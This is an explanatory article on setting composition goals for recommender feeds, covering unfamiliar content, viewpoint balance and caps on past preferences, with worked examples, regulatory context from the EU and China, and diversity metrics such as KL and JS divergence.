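# Setting composition goals for recommender feeds: unfamiliar content, viewpoint balance and limits on past preferences

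## How a feed is put together and what a composition goal adds

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a very large stock for each user of an online service and puts them in order. On a social network or video app, the result is usually a feed that the user scrolls through. Most recommenders build the feed by estimating, separately for each item, how likely the user is to click, watch or like it, and then showing the items with the highest estimates. Engineers use the word "slate" for the ordered list that a user receives in response to one request.

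A composition goal is a requirement on the slate as a whole. It might require that a tenth of the posts cover subjects the user has never looked at, that political posts come from more than one side, or that no subject takes up more than half the slate. No single post can meet or break such a requirement, so a system that evaluates posts one at a time has no obvious step at which to apply it.

### From billions of items to one slate

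Running a large prediction model on every item for every user would take far too long, so recommenders work in stages, with faster methods first and slower ones last. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes these stages on a short-video platform with billions of users. In the first stage, retrieval, several systems working in parallel each select promising videos from a stock of billions. A ranking system then scores and sorts these candidates, which number in the hundreds. In the last stage, packing, the platform builds the slate from the sorted candidates, diversifying the list and pursuing its various business goals.

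The number of stages and their names vary. *UniRec* (2026) describes logs from the Chinese video app Kuaishou in which the system cuts 8,000 candidates to 3,000, then to 500, 100 and 10, and finally shows 6. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the 2025 code of the social network X, formerly Twitter, gathers about 1,700 posts for each request. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest from about 35 other sources that match posts to the user's interests and past behaviour. *E2E-GRec* (2025) calls the final stage re-ranking and lists diversity, fairness and making money among its purposes.

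Composition goals mostly belong in this final stage, because the list doesn't exist until then. But the final stage can only choose from what the earlier stages pass on. Kuaishou's last step chooses 6 videos out of 10, so if all 10 are football clips, the 6 will be too. A designer who wants a different mix may have to change what the system retrieves as well as how it assembles the final list.

### How several predictions become one score

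Engagement means measured user activity, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and return visits. Which activities count depends on the business, and De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, also include purchases. A modern ranking model usually predicts several of these activities at once. For example, the model in *DRanker* (2026) produces an engagement score and an expected length of engagement for each film or series on the Disney+ homepage.

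Sorting needs a single number, so the platform has to combine the predictions. The commonest way is a weighted sum. For a video app it could look like this:

score = (weight for a click × probability of a click) + (weight for a minute watched × expected minutes) + (weight for a like × probability of a like)

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that data can show whether the predicted reaction in each term is right or wrong, while the weight is the platform's judgment of what that reaction is worth. A weighted sum also lets any reaction substitute for any other at a fixed rate, so a post that nobody will reply to can still rank high if enough people will like it.

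Some platforms do more than add up reactions. According to *OneRank* (2026), the shopping site Shopee multiplies the probability of a click by the probability of a purchase and by the price to get the expected value of the sale. It then adds a term for advertising revenue and another for relevance to the user's search, with coefficients that its engineers tune.

X is the best-documented example. When it released its code in 2023 (still as Twitter), it became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. In August 2026 it published new weights, which Social Media Today listed as about 20 points for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost, 0.5 for a like, −43 for a tap on "not interested" and −234 for a report. The weights change over time. A reply was worth 13.5 in 2023, and *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named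 Mick's own reading of the code in early December 2026, gives 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested".

Some invented probabilities show the effect of the August weights. Suppose the model predicts, for a football clip, a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply, a 0.2% chance that the user copies the link and a 0.1% chance of "not interested". The score is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.043 = 0.097. A post about astronomy has the same chances of a like, a reply and a copied link, but a 0.3% chance of "not interested", because the user has never shown any interest in the subject. Its score is 0.14 − 0.129 = 0.011. The increase of 0.2 percentage points in the chance of "not interested" cuts the score by nearly nine-tenths. If unfamiliar subjects carry a somewhat higher risk of dismissal, which seems likely, weights like these push them well down the list even when the user would probably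 have enjoyed them.

A high score is also weak evidence that the user approves of a post, because an angry reply raises the score just as a friendly one does. Researchers compared the values X users professed with the values in the posts they saw. 404 Media reported that posts from accounts the users followed matched their values, but the content the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with those values.

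### Why sorting leaves the mix to chance

Imagine a user, Martin, whose clicks over the past year went 60% to football, 25% to cooking and 15% to politics. Suppose an accurate ranking model predicts, on average, a 6% chance that he clicks a football post, 5% for a recipe and 4% for a political post. There are several hundred candidates, most of them about football. Individual posts vary around these averages, so the top twenty might hold one recipe, two posts on politics and seventeen on football, which would then make up 85% of his feed compared with 60% of his past clicks.

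The 85% figure depends on how many football posts the retrieval systems happened to return that day and how narrowly those posts outscored the rest. Nobody at the platform chose it, and more accurate predictions would not bring it any closer to 60%. De Pasquale and colleagues make the more general point that ranking concentrates attention at the top of the list, so small differences in score can produce large differences in exposure (the attention each item gets), even when every score is exactly right.

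X deliberately keeps a post's score separate from the mix of posts in the feed. The code it released in January 2026 prevents the ranking model from comparing candidate posts with one another, so a post gets the same score whatever else is in the batch. According to PPC Land, the engineering reasons are that scores stay consistent and the system can store and reuse them. The drawback is that the seventeenth football post gets the same score it would have got as the first.

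After scoring posts, X corrects for one kind of repetition by lowering the scores of further posts by the same author, according to codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*. This simple composition rule would do little for Martin, because posts from seventeen different football accounts would not trigger it. Another adjustment works against unfamiliar sources. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code multiplies the score of any post from an account the user does not follow by a factor that defaults to 0.75, though X can override this default in production.

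The same audit found that X could measure the political mix of a user's feed but had set no target for it. When X switches the feature on, its language model Grok labels each post as left, right or neutral, and the system can log how many of each it served to a given user. Nothing in the released code uses these labels to filter or rank posts.

### The feedback loop

The example so far has assumed that Martin's interests are fixed. In practice, his feed affects the record used to build his next feed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines the feedback loop as a cycle in which people's choices supply the data that train the recommender, and its recommendations influence their later choices.

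The cycle starts because people can respond only to what they were shown, which researchers call exposure bias. Martin has never clicked on a post about astronomy. He may dislike the subject, or he may never have had a post about it in his feed, and the log looks the same in both cases. Because his feed has seventeen football posts, most of his clicks this week will be on football. When the platform retrains its model on those clicks, football's share of his record has grown from 60% towards 85%, and the model has less evidence than before for its predictions about everything else. Su and colleagues describe how users end up confined to an ever narrower set of content while much of what the platform holds stays undiscovered.

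The strength of the effect is less certain than the mechanism. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated it with the purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. At each step, a simulated user either took an item from the recommender's list, with a fixed probability, or chose independently, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the results at regular intervals. The variety of what each person consumed fell over time with every recommender tested. Yet at the end of the runs, users who relied more on recommendations could look more varied than those who relied on them less. Comparing users at one point instead of following them over time may partly explain why some earlier studies found that recommenders broaden individual consumption and others found that they narrow it.

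Some of the narrowing in the simulation may come from the assumed habits of its users and would occur without a recommender, because even when users chose independently, 40% of their options came from the things they had consumed most often before. The simulation is good evidence that the loop can narrow a feed, but a poor guide to how much it does so on any real platform.

### Three goals for one feed

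There are three quite different things one might want to change about Martin's feed.

One composition goal is to guarantee a minimum share of unfamiliar content. Su and colleagues separate two versions of this. User exploration shows people subjects outside their recorded interests to find out whether they like them. Item exploration shows new or little-seen items to find out how good the items are. Platforms have tested item exploration by reserving slots for such items. A feed can do one kind of exploration without the other. For example, a football podcast with thirty listeners is a good candidate for item exploration, but adding it to Martin's feed would leave the feed as full of football as before.

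Another is viewpoint balance, a target for how the feed divides exposure among political or other positions. Martin's two political posts both come from left-leaning outlets, and a balance rule might replace one of them with a post from the right. (A related method, bridging, raises the score of items that people who usually disagree both approve of.)

The last goal limits how much of the feed can be based on past preferences. The simplest form is an exposure cap, such as at most eight football posts in twenty. A gentler form, calibration, matches the proportions of topics in the feed to those in the user's history, which would bring football back to about 60% of Martin's feed.

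The table shows what could happen to his slate of twenty posts if the platform applied one rule at a time.

| Rule | Football | Cooking | Politics, left | Politics, right | Subjects new to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by score only | 17 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| At least five posts on new subjects | 12 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Equal numbers from left and right | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At most eight football posts | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

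Adding five posts on new subjects makes a quarter of the feed unfamiliar but leaves its politics as one-sided as before. The feed could even become more one-sided if some of the new posts covered housing or climate policy from the same side. The balanced slate contains nothing unfamiliar, provided the right-leaning post comes from an outlet he already reads now and then. The cap on football has perhaps the least expected result, because the freed places go to the posts with the next-highest scores. Those posts match his other established interests, so he gets more recipes and five left-leaning posts instead of two. A platform that announces a more "diverse" feed could mean any of the changes in these rows, and evidence that one of them helps users is only weak evidence about the others.

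In theory, all three goals can reduce the value of a slate. If that value is the sum of the scores in the slate, sorting by score gives the highest possible total, so any rule that changes the list can only lower the total or leave it the same. For example, replacing five posts that each have a 6% chance of a click with five at 3% loses 0.15 expected clicks, out of roughly 1.2 for the whole slate.

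The real loss could be smaller or larger than that. Predictions are least reliable for the subjects where the user has the least history. The sum also leaves out boredom, though a seventeenth football post is probably worth less to Martin than a first. And some effects take months to appear. Su and colleagues note that ordinary short experiments on exploration often find engagement flat or slightly down, and argue that such experiments miss the long-term benefit. De Pasquale and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that fairness measures optimised over time can improve a platform's overall performance. Whether that holds in practice has to be settled separately for unfamiliar content, viewpoint balance and limits on past preferences, by looking at what each does for users and how much it reduces engagement.

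## Deciding what mix to aim for, and on whose authority

A rule that a tenth of Martin's feed must cover unfamiliar subjects needs a reason for choosing a tenth and someone entitled to choose it. The same goes for an equal split between left and right, or a limit of eight football posts. A target can come from the user's history, the user's stated wishes, the mix of content available, a publisher's mission, or the law. These sources justify different targets, and designers can easily cite one in support of a target that only another could justify.

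### History, wishes and supply

One argument for basing the target on Martin's history is that he made those choices himself, so matching their proportions respects them better than accepting whatever mix sorting produces. But his history can't support any target for astronomy, which he may never have been shown. And because of the feedback loop, a target tied to his history would drift towards whatever the feed already shows him most.

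Researchers rely on reading history partly because their data record clicks. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) reviewed 314 papers on news recommendation from 2022 to 2024. Of the 171 that built and tested a model, 98 used the same public dataset, a log of what readers of Microsoft's MSN News clicked and ignored. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek conclude that such datasets are mostly useful for building systems that serve readers' short-term preferences, and lack much of the information needed for other goals.

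Stated wishes are better evidence of what Martin wants on reflection, and they can cover subjects missing from his history. He could tell the platform that he would like less football and some science, for example through an editable list of interests like Meta's. But few people use such settings. In a 248-person experiment, Moeller, Löcherbach and colleagues gave people a news recommender with adjustable settings. The settings made participants feel more in control but no more satisfied, and participants made little use of them. A policy that relies on settings therefore leaves many users with a default that somebody else has to choose.

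A platform could also match the feed's mix to the supply. If 30% of the day's political articles lean right, so would 30% of those in Martin's feed. This supports the modest claim that the recommender adds no slant of its own, but it can't show that the supply was fair to begin with. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) acknowledge this limitation of their own measures in *Recommenders with a mission*. On an open platform the supply is also easy to manipulate, because a campaign can increase its share of the target by posting more often.

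### What readers do when they can set the mix

Harambam et al. (2019) argued that people's feeds would become broader if they used the controls, because control encourages people to explore beyond their known interests. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* and found mixed results.

They recruited 102 American voters through Amazon's crowdwork site in late 2021 and built each of them a personal recommender of political news. The recommenders drew on 40,000 articles rated from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative), with equal numbers at each of the five ratings. The voters first answered questions about their views on eleven topics, such as abortion and taxes, and their interest in each. Then they voted articles up or down, one at a time, until they had cast thirty votes, which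 took about an hour.

Half the participants could only vote. The other half could also open a page of sliders, which also appeared automatically after every five articles. One set of sliders showed the average political position of their top 200 articles on each topic, and another showed each topic's share. Moving a slider re-ranked the articles immediately.

Liu and colleagues compared each person's top 200 articles before the first vote and after the last, measuring extremeness as the average distance from the political centre on a scale from 0 to 2. In the third of people whose feeds started out most extreme, extremeness fell by 0.40 with sliders and hardly changed without them. The middle third showed much the same pattern. In the least extreme third, feeds became slightly more extreme with sliders and slightly less extreme without them. Slider users seem to have been moving towards a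 level of partisanship that suited them, whether their feeds started above or below it.

Political diversity, a separate measure, is highest when the top 200 articles divide equally among the five ratings. It fell by about the same amount in both groups (0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without, on a scale from 0 to 1). The two results are compatible because someone who replaces a mix of strongly liberal and strongly conservative articles with centrist ones gets a feed that is both less extreme and less varied. But sliders seemed to slow the narrowing for people who started with moderately diverse feeds.

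The design of the sliders may explain part of this. Each slider set an average, and an average of zero can mean articles from both sides or from neither. Readers could not ask for both liberal and conservative views on taxes, which is the kind of request a composition goal would express. The evidence is also limited, because each third of the sample had only 34 people, split between the two conditions. None of the differences between the conditions meets the stricter significance threshold that Liu and colleagues calculated to account for multiple tests. The experiment is decent evidence that controls let people shift their feeds, but it gives little reason to expect that the controls will make feeds broader.

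### Four models of democracy and four front pages

A newspaper or public broadcaster can base its target on its mission. *Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020) argues that the kind of diversity an organisation should pursue depends on its editorial mission and business model. A mission, unlike a reader's history, can justify showing things the reader never asked for. This justification transfers poorly to a general-purpose social network, whose users didn't sign up for an editorial mission. A mission such as "informing the public" is also too vague to determine a numerical target.

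In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019), Helberger worked out what a recommender should do under different theories of democracy. Vrijenhoek and colleagues then turned her typology into metrics.

In the liberal model, citizens know best what they need to read, so the recommender follows their interests closely. Their main political duty is to vote, so they need warnings of crises and some information around elections, but can otherwise spend their time on whatever they like. Helberger points out that a narrow feed can be useful in this model because it helps people become experts in the subjects they care about.

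In the participatory model, citizens should take an active part in politics. Readers may get different articles, but they should all get the same main topics, with viewpoints in proportion to their weight in society. Deliberative theorists add that people form their opinions by arguing with others. A deliberative recommender would therefore give opposing views equal space, however many people hold them, and favour a calm tone. Personalisation is useful in this model too, because a system with data on a reader's opinions can find arguments that reader has not yet met.

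Critical theorists object that polite, balanced debate hides inequality. Their recommender would give prominence to marginalised voices and make room for anger.

Suppose Martin gets his news from a site that shows him twelve articles. Parliament is debating a rent bill, and the site has sixty articles on it: thirty present the left-wing government's case, twenty the opposition's, and ten that of people in temporary housing. Suppose also that editors following any of the last three models give the bill half the page, although the theories don't specify a share.

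| Model | Football and cooking | Government | Opposition | People in temporary housing | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Whatever he prefers |
| Participatory | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Empathetic |
| Deliberative | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Impartial |
| Critical | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Emotional |

The liberal row follows his reading history, which is 15% politics, all of it from the left. The others differ only in how they divide the six articles on the bill, and each division requires a further decision. The participatory page copies the proportions of the sixty articles. If the site's reporters interview ministers more often than tenants, the page reproduces that imbalance as though it reflected society. Equal space depends on how one counts positions, since an opposition of two parties with separate policies could count as two. For the critical page, somebody has to decide who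 is marginalised. Vrijenhoek and colleagues note that there is no internationally agreed definition of a minority, and want the criteria to be open to audit. They also apply the equal split across all of a system's recommendations, so a single page may be uneven.

Helberger thinks none of the models is a gold standard. She expects to find the liberal recommender on social media, sees the deliberative one as a good fit for public service media, and doubts that a critical one would develop under normal market conditions. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* criticises this literature for neglecting another democratic theory, agonism, which treats political conflict as permanent and aims to make it productive.

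Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of model to the media company. That seems reasonable for one newspaper among many, because a reader who dislikes its choice can buy another. It is less convincing for a platform where most of a country follows the news.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main law is the Digital Services Act. Article 27 (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires a platform that uses a recommender to set out the recommender's main parameters in plain language in its terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If the platform offers several ways of ranking, it must let users switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface where the ranked content appears. The article doesn't require a platform to offer more than one.

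Article 38 requires platforms that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option for each recommender that is not based on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* also applies the duty to very large search engines. The rule gives users a choice but does not set the mix of content. A platform could comply by listing the most popular posts in the country, which during a World Cup might give Martin even more football than his personalised feed.

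Two other articles bear more directly on composition. Article 34 requires the largest services to assess their systemic risks every year, including effects on media pluralism, elections and users' mental well-being, and to consider how the design of their recommenders contributes to those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks and lists changes to the recommender among the possible measures. A composition goal could be such a measure, but the law doesn't require one or set any proportions.

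Amazon challenged these duties, asking the General Court of the European Union (2025) to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, to free it from Article 38 and from a duty to publish an archive of advertisements. The court dismissed the case on 19 November 2025. According to the press release *DSA* (2025) from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the court found that an option without profiling may restrict how a platform presents products, but that consumer protection justifies the interference with the platform's freedom of expression. AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025) reported that Amazon intended to appeal. If requiring one extra option is an interference that needs justifying, a legal quota for political viewpoints would presumably need a much stronger justification.

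The Commission has since applied the risk articles to the design of a feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users. Its text, as reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, said TikTok needed to make changes, including adapting its recommender, but left the outcome of the investigation open. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Computer Weekly's *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. The wider investigation, which began in February 2024, also covers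 the recommender's "rabbit hole effect", according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*. That effect concerns what fills a feed over time, though the Commission's main complaint in February was about compulsive use.

China regulates composition more directly. Under Article 11 of its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, services must give prominence to information that fits "mainstream values" in places such as home pages and trending lists. The rules also contain a choice provision much like Europe's. Under Article 17, a service must offer either an option that ignores the user's personal characteristics or an easy way to switch recommendations off, and must let users choose or delete the tags that describe them. In November 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies launched a campaign, due to last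 until February 2025, against several algorithmic practices, including the "information cocoon", a common Chinese term for a feed that narrows to a user's tastes. The agencies told platforms to build safeguards against cocoons and make recommendations more varied, and forbade them to push highly similar content that gets users hooked.

These instructions set requirements for the mix itself, though the campaign notice gave no minimum share for unfamiliar content. They also show a danger in letting the state set the target. A service can follow both by showing Martin more cooking, science and travel, with official views at the top of the page. His feed would cover more subjects but perhaps fewer political opinions.

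### The charge of paternalism

An obvious objection is that Martin likes football and nobody asked the platform to improve his tastes. Helberger describes the liberal version of this objection, which holds that how people spend their time is their own business as long as they respect others' basic rights. She also accepts that nudging readers towards worthier material raises awkward questions about where informing ends and manipulation begins.

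One reply is that ranking by engagement is also a choice made on Martin's behalf, since X chose the weights in its scoring formula without his input. Helberger finds that under liberal theory any preselected feed is suspect if users can't understand or adjust it, which gives this reply some support. The reply removes one argument against composition goals by showing that there is no neutral feed to fall back on, but a platform doesn't gain the right to make a choice its users didn't ask for just because it already makes one.

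A better reply is that what people click can differ from what they would choose on reflection. The finding that X's algorithm tended to amplify posts at odds with users' professed values supports this, as does the slider experiment. After their thirty votes, participants without sliders agreed that they had seen diverse political perspectives, but agreement dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues showed them a chart of those articles' political positions. These participants had not knowingly chosen a narrow feed, so widening it would not have overridden a decision they had made.

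But the same experiment gives reason not to assume that everyone wants variety. People who could see and change their political mix still ended up, on average, with a less diverse one. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that some readers seek out opposing views while others are put off by them, so a single target will suit one group at the expense of the other.

How much the complaint matters depends on the goal. A few posts on new subjects serve Martin's own interests, and he can judge the result himself. If astronomy bores him, he can dismiss it, and the platform gets information about his tastes. A limit on football is also easy to defend if he can see it and lift it. Viewpoint balance is harder to defend because much of its benefit is supposed to go to other people, who would live among better-informed or more tolerant voters. It needs the authority of a law or of a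 mission that Martin knew about when he chose the service. An off switch would answer the complaint here too, but the readers most likely to use it are probably those with the most one-sided feeds.

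## Writing the mix down as a measurable target

Before anyone can check a rule such as "at least a tenth of Martin's feed must be unfamiliar", the designer has to decide what to label, who assigns the labels, what period to count over and how to calculate the share. Otherwise, two engineers could follow the rule and build very different feeds. One might count a new football league as unfamiliar and apply the tenth to every screen, while the other might count only new subjects and apply it to a whole month.

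### Choosing the labels

Topic, source and author are the easiest attributes to count, because a platform usually has them on record. Stance and framing are harder to count, because a person or a program has to read the post. A frame is the aspect of a subject that an article stresses. For example, one article might treat the rent bill as a question of cost and another as a question of fairness. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) uses frames as the attribute to vary. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek add style and format, such as simple explainers for newcomers and long background pieces for readers who know the subject well.

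Labels can come from editors, authors, paid annotators or software. Editors' categories are probably the most consistent, but most social networks have no editors. Authors have an incentive to pick whichever label gets them more reach. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek found no ready-made software for labeling viewpoints, and they expect non-experts to label them inconsistently.

Researchers therefore often use proxies. In *D-RDW*, Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025) use mentions of political parties to stand in for viewpoints, so an article attacking the opposition can get the same label as one defending it. In *RADio*, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) count a person named in an article as a minority voice if the software can't match the name to a Wikipedia page. They acknowledge this is a large oversimplification.

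Some posts fit several labels. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) says the usual method is to split such an item equally among its labels, so a film with four genres adds a quarter to each. A post about what footballers eat would add half a post to football and half to cooking. If posts counted in full toward every label, a football post that mentions the moon could count as a whole post toward an astronomy quota.

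### The counting period

A small target share can't be met exactly if it is measured over too few videos. On a screen of six videos, a 10% target comes to 0.6 of a video, so the feed must show either no unfamiliar videos or at least 17%. Over a week of 300 videos, the target is 30, but the feed could show all 30 on Sunday night. Adding a limit on the gap between unfamiliar videos would prevent this.

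News also changes from day to day. In the MSN News data that Vrijenhoek and colleagues used, sport received 12.5% of clicks over six days but 24.6% on one other day. A strict daily target would work against readers' interest in whatever has just happened.

Measuring over a longer period makes almost any feed look better, though. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues added each user's earlier recommendations to the count, the gap between the recommended topics and the user's history shrank by 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But it also shrank by 0.03 for articles picked at random, because a longer list is more likely to include rarer topics.

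Search researchers face the same choice. The evaluation in *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (2020) repeated each query many times and added up each author's exposure across the resulting rankings, so a system could put one author first in one ranking and another first in the next.

If the label depends on the user's past, the designer must also decide how far back to look. *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a method that searches each user's history for the period that best represents their current interests, since older records can misrepresent them.

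### Floors, ceilings and full distributions

A floor sets a minimum for one kind of content, and a ceiling sets a maximum. Both leave the rest of the feed unspecified, so they are easy to satisfy and explain.

A full distribution fixes a share for every label, and each share has to be justified. Li and colleagues wrote one for a list of twenty Danish news articles. Three articles should mention only government parties, three only opposition parties, three both, three at least one independent or foreign party, and eight no party at all. The list should also split 4, 6, 6 and 4 across four levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive.

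An equal split still depends on how somebody drew the categories. With nine categories, each gets 11%. If an editor splits sport into football, tennis and cycling, sport's total rises to 27%. In *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) tested an equal split on articles from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, which meant giving music as much space as news. Their other target copied the mix of articles that editors had put forward as candidates, which is easier to justify at a newspaper.

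### Measuring the distance from a target

For a floor or a ceiling, a simple share is enough:

share of a topic = posts on the topic ÷ all posts

Martin's slate has 17 football posts, 1 recipe and 2 posts on politics, so football's share is 17 ÷ 20 = 85%. If the target is at least 25% unfamiliar posts, a 20-post slate with two of them has only 10%, which is 15 percentage points short.

Entropy measures how evenly a whole list divides among its topics. If p(x) is the share of topic x, then

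entropy = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy measures how varied a feed is, but not whether it has the intended mix. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) uses it to measure the ideological variety of recommended videos. Martin's slate has an entropy of 0.75 bits, compared with 1.35 for his click history (60% football, 25% cooking, 15% politics) and 1.58 for an equal split among three topics, which is the maximum. But a feed with 85% politics, 10% cooking and 5% football would also have an entropy of 0.75 bits.

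To compare a feed with a particular target, researchers most often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With P as the target and Q as the slate,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) ÷ Q(x))

If Martin's history is the target, the terms for football, cooking and politics are −0.30, 0.58 and 0.09, which add up to 0.37. A perfect match would give 0. Most of the divergence comes from cooking, which should make up a quarter of the slate but makes up a twentieth.

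If the slate contained no recipes, the formula would divide by zero and give an infinite result. The standard fix is to blend a little of the target into the slate's shares before calculating, and Corrêa da Silva and Jannach give 1% as a common amount. With a 1% blend, replacing Martin's only recipe with an eighteenth football post raises the divergence from 0.35 to 1.40. With a 0.1% blend, it would rise to 2.23 instead, so a KL figure means little unless the blend is published with it.

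The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this problem by comparing both distributions with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q) ÷ 2

JS divergence always lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on which distribution comes first. Martin's slate scores 0.072, or 0.150 without the recipe. Some researchers report the square root instead, here 0.27 and 0.39, so results from different papers are comparable only if they use the same version. The choice between KL and JS seems to matter less. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues scored six recommenders with both, the rankings were nearly the same.

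Both divergences treat labels as unrelated, so replacing an article from one left-wing party with one from another left-wing party can change the score as much as replacing it with one from the far right.

### Counting position as well as number

All these measures give the same result whatever order the posts are in, but users see the top of a feed more often than the bottom. Position-weighted exposure corrects for this by giving each position a weight and dividing the weight of the posts that count by the total. The usual logarithmic discount is

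weight = 1 ÷ log₂(position + 1)

The first position has a weight of 1, the second 0.63 and the third 0.5, falling to 0.29 at the tenth. The ten weights add up to 4.54. Two unfamiliar posts at the top of a ten-post feed get 1.63 ÷ 4.54 = 36% of the exposure. At the bottom they get 0.59 ÷ 4.54 = 13%, although they are 20% of the posts in both cases.

| Weight of each position | Share if the two posts are in positions 1 and 2 | Share if they are in positions 9 and 10 |
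|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 20% |
| 1 ÷ log₂(position + 1) | 36% | 13% |
| 1 ÷ position | 51% | 7% |

Vrijenhoek and colleagues chose the discount in the last row because news readers interact with only a small fraction of what is on offer. But either formula is a guess about user behaviour. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use a logarithmic discount in their examples and point out that a platform can replace it with the measured fraction of users who look at each position. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) lists ways to measure this, including eye-tracking and swap experiments, which move items between positions and compare the clicks. An app that logs which posts appear on the screen can get a good estimate more easily.

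The five RADio metrics combine position weights with the square root of the JS divergence. They differ in what they count and what they compare the counts with.

| Metric | What it counts in the recommended list | What it compares this with |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics, or how hard the text is to read | The user's reading history |
| Fragmentation | News stories | Other users' recommendations |
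| Activation | Strength of emotion | All available articles |
| Representation | Viewpoints, such as parties mentioned | All available articles |
| Alternative voices | People from minority and majority groups | All available articles |

Without weights, the distance between the topics in Martin's slate and those in his history is 0.27, whatever the order of the items. With weights of 1 ÷ position, it is 0.10 if the recipe and the two political posts come first and 0.39 if they come last.

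Whether a low score is good depends on the newspaper's goals. A newspaper that follows the deliberative model wants low fragmentation, so that readers share the same stories, while one that follows the liberal model can accept a high score. The weights are optional. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) switches them off because it studies the diversity of candidate articles regardless of their order. Designers can use existing code, since *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) includes the metrics in an open framework and Vrijenhoek offers a simplified version of the code in *RADio-*.

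### What readers want, are shown and read

Even position-weighted exposure only estimates what a user had a chance to see. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared what readers of a mobile news app said they wanted, what the app recommended and what they clicked. The logs from January to June 2026 contained 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks.

Declared interests were only a rough guide to reading. For 77% of the 698 users with enough data, the category they clicked most was among their declared interests, compared with 62% when those interests were randomly exchanged between users. The match was weaker for each user's three most-clicked categories. On average, only 23% of the categories in either this group or the user's declared interests were in both.

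The recommendations accounted for little of the reading. Of 11,440 clicks on days when the user had a logged recommendation list, 11.3% were on articles in that list. Lists of the same size drawn at random from that day's recommended articles would have contained 9.1% of the clicked articles. Most clicks came from elsewhere in the app, 65% of them from headline sections.

Clicks were also much less varied than the app's recommendations. The largest category made up 37% of recommendations and 69% of clicks. Entropy, rescaled so that an equal split scores 1, was 0.84 for recommendations and 0.54 for clicks.

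Part of that difference arises because someone who clicks five articles can't cover as many categories as a list of a hundred. Park therefore compared each user's clicks with random samples of the same size from that user's recommendations. The average entropy gap was then only 0.03 among users with at least five clicks, and close to zero among those with at least ten. But clicks were still more concentrated in a group of 251 users with fuller records. The largest category's share was about 7 percentage points higher in clicks than in the matched samples, and the sum of squared shares, another measure of concentration, was 0.08 higher.

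The logs can't establish that readers turned down a varied mix of articles, because they record which articles were on a recommendation list but not whether those articles ever appeared on the screen. They also don't record everything the headline sections displayed, and if those sections were narrow, the clicks would be narrow too. The study covers one app, and a click doesn't show that anyone read the article. But the study is good evidence that a platform can't infer varied reading from varied recommendations.

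Even if Martin sees every post, unfamiliar posts can get a smaller share of his attention than the target sets. Suppose his slate has five unfamiliar posts, each with a 3% chance of a click, and fifteen familiar ones at 6%. Unfamiliar posts are 25% of the slate but only 14% of his expected clicks. If he also leaves the app before reaching some of them, or reads mostly through notifications, their share falls further. It is more sensible to set the target in exposure and report clicks and reading time beside it, because the platform could meet a click target with clickbait about astronomy.

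### Targets met only on paper

The easiest way to make a feed look closer to its target is to use broad categories, because merging two categories never increases KL or JS divergence. In Vrijenhoek and colleagues' data, the average distance between recommendations and reading history was about 0.6 with broad categories such as sport and about 0.8 with subcategories such as American football. To check whether an improvement is real, a team can recalculate the new feed's score with finer categories and compare it with the old feed's score at the same level of detail.

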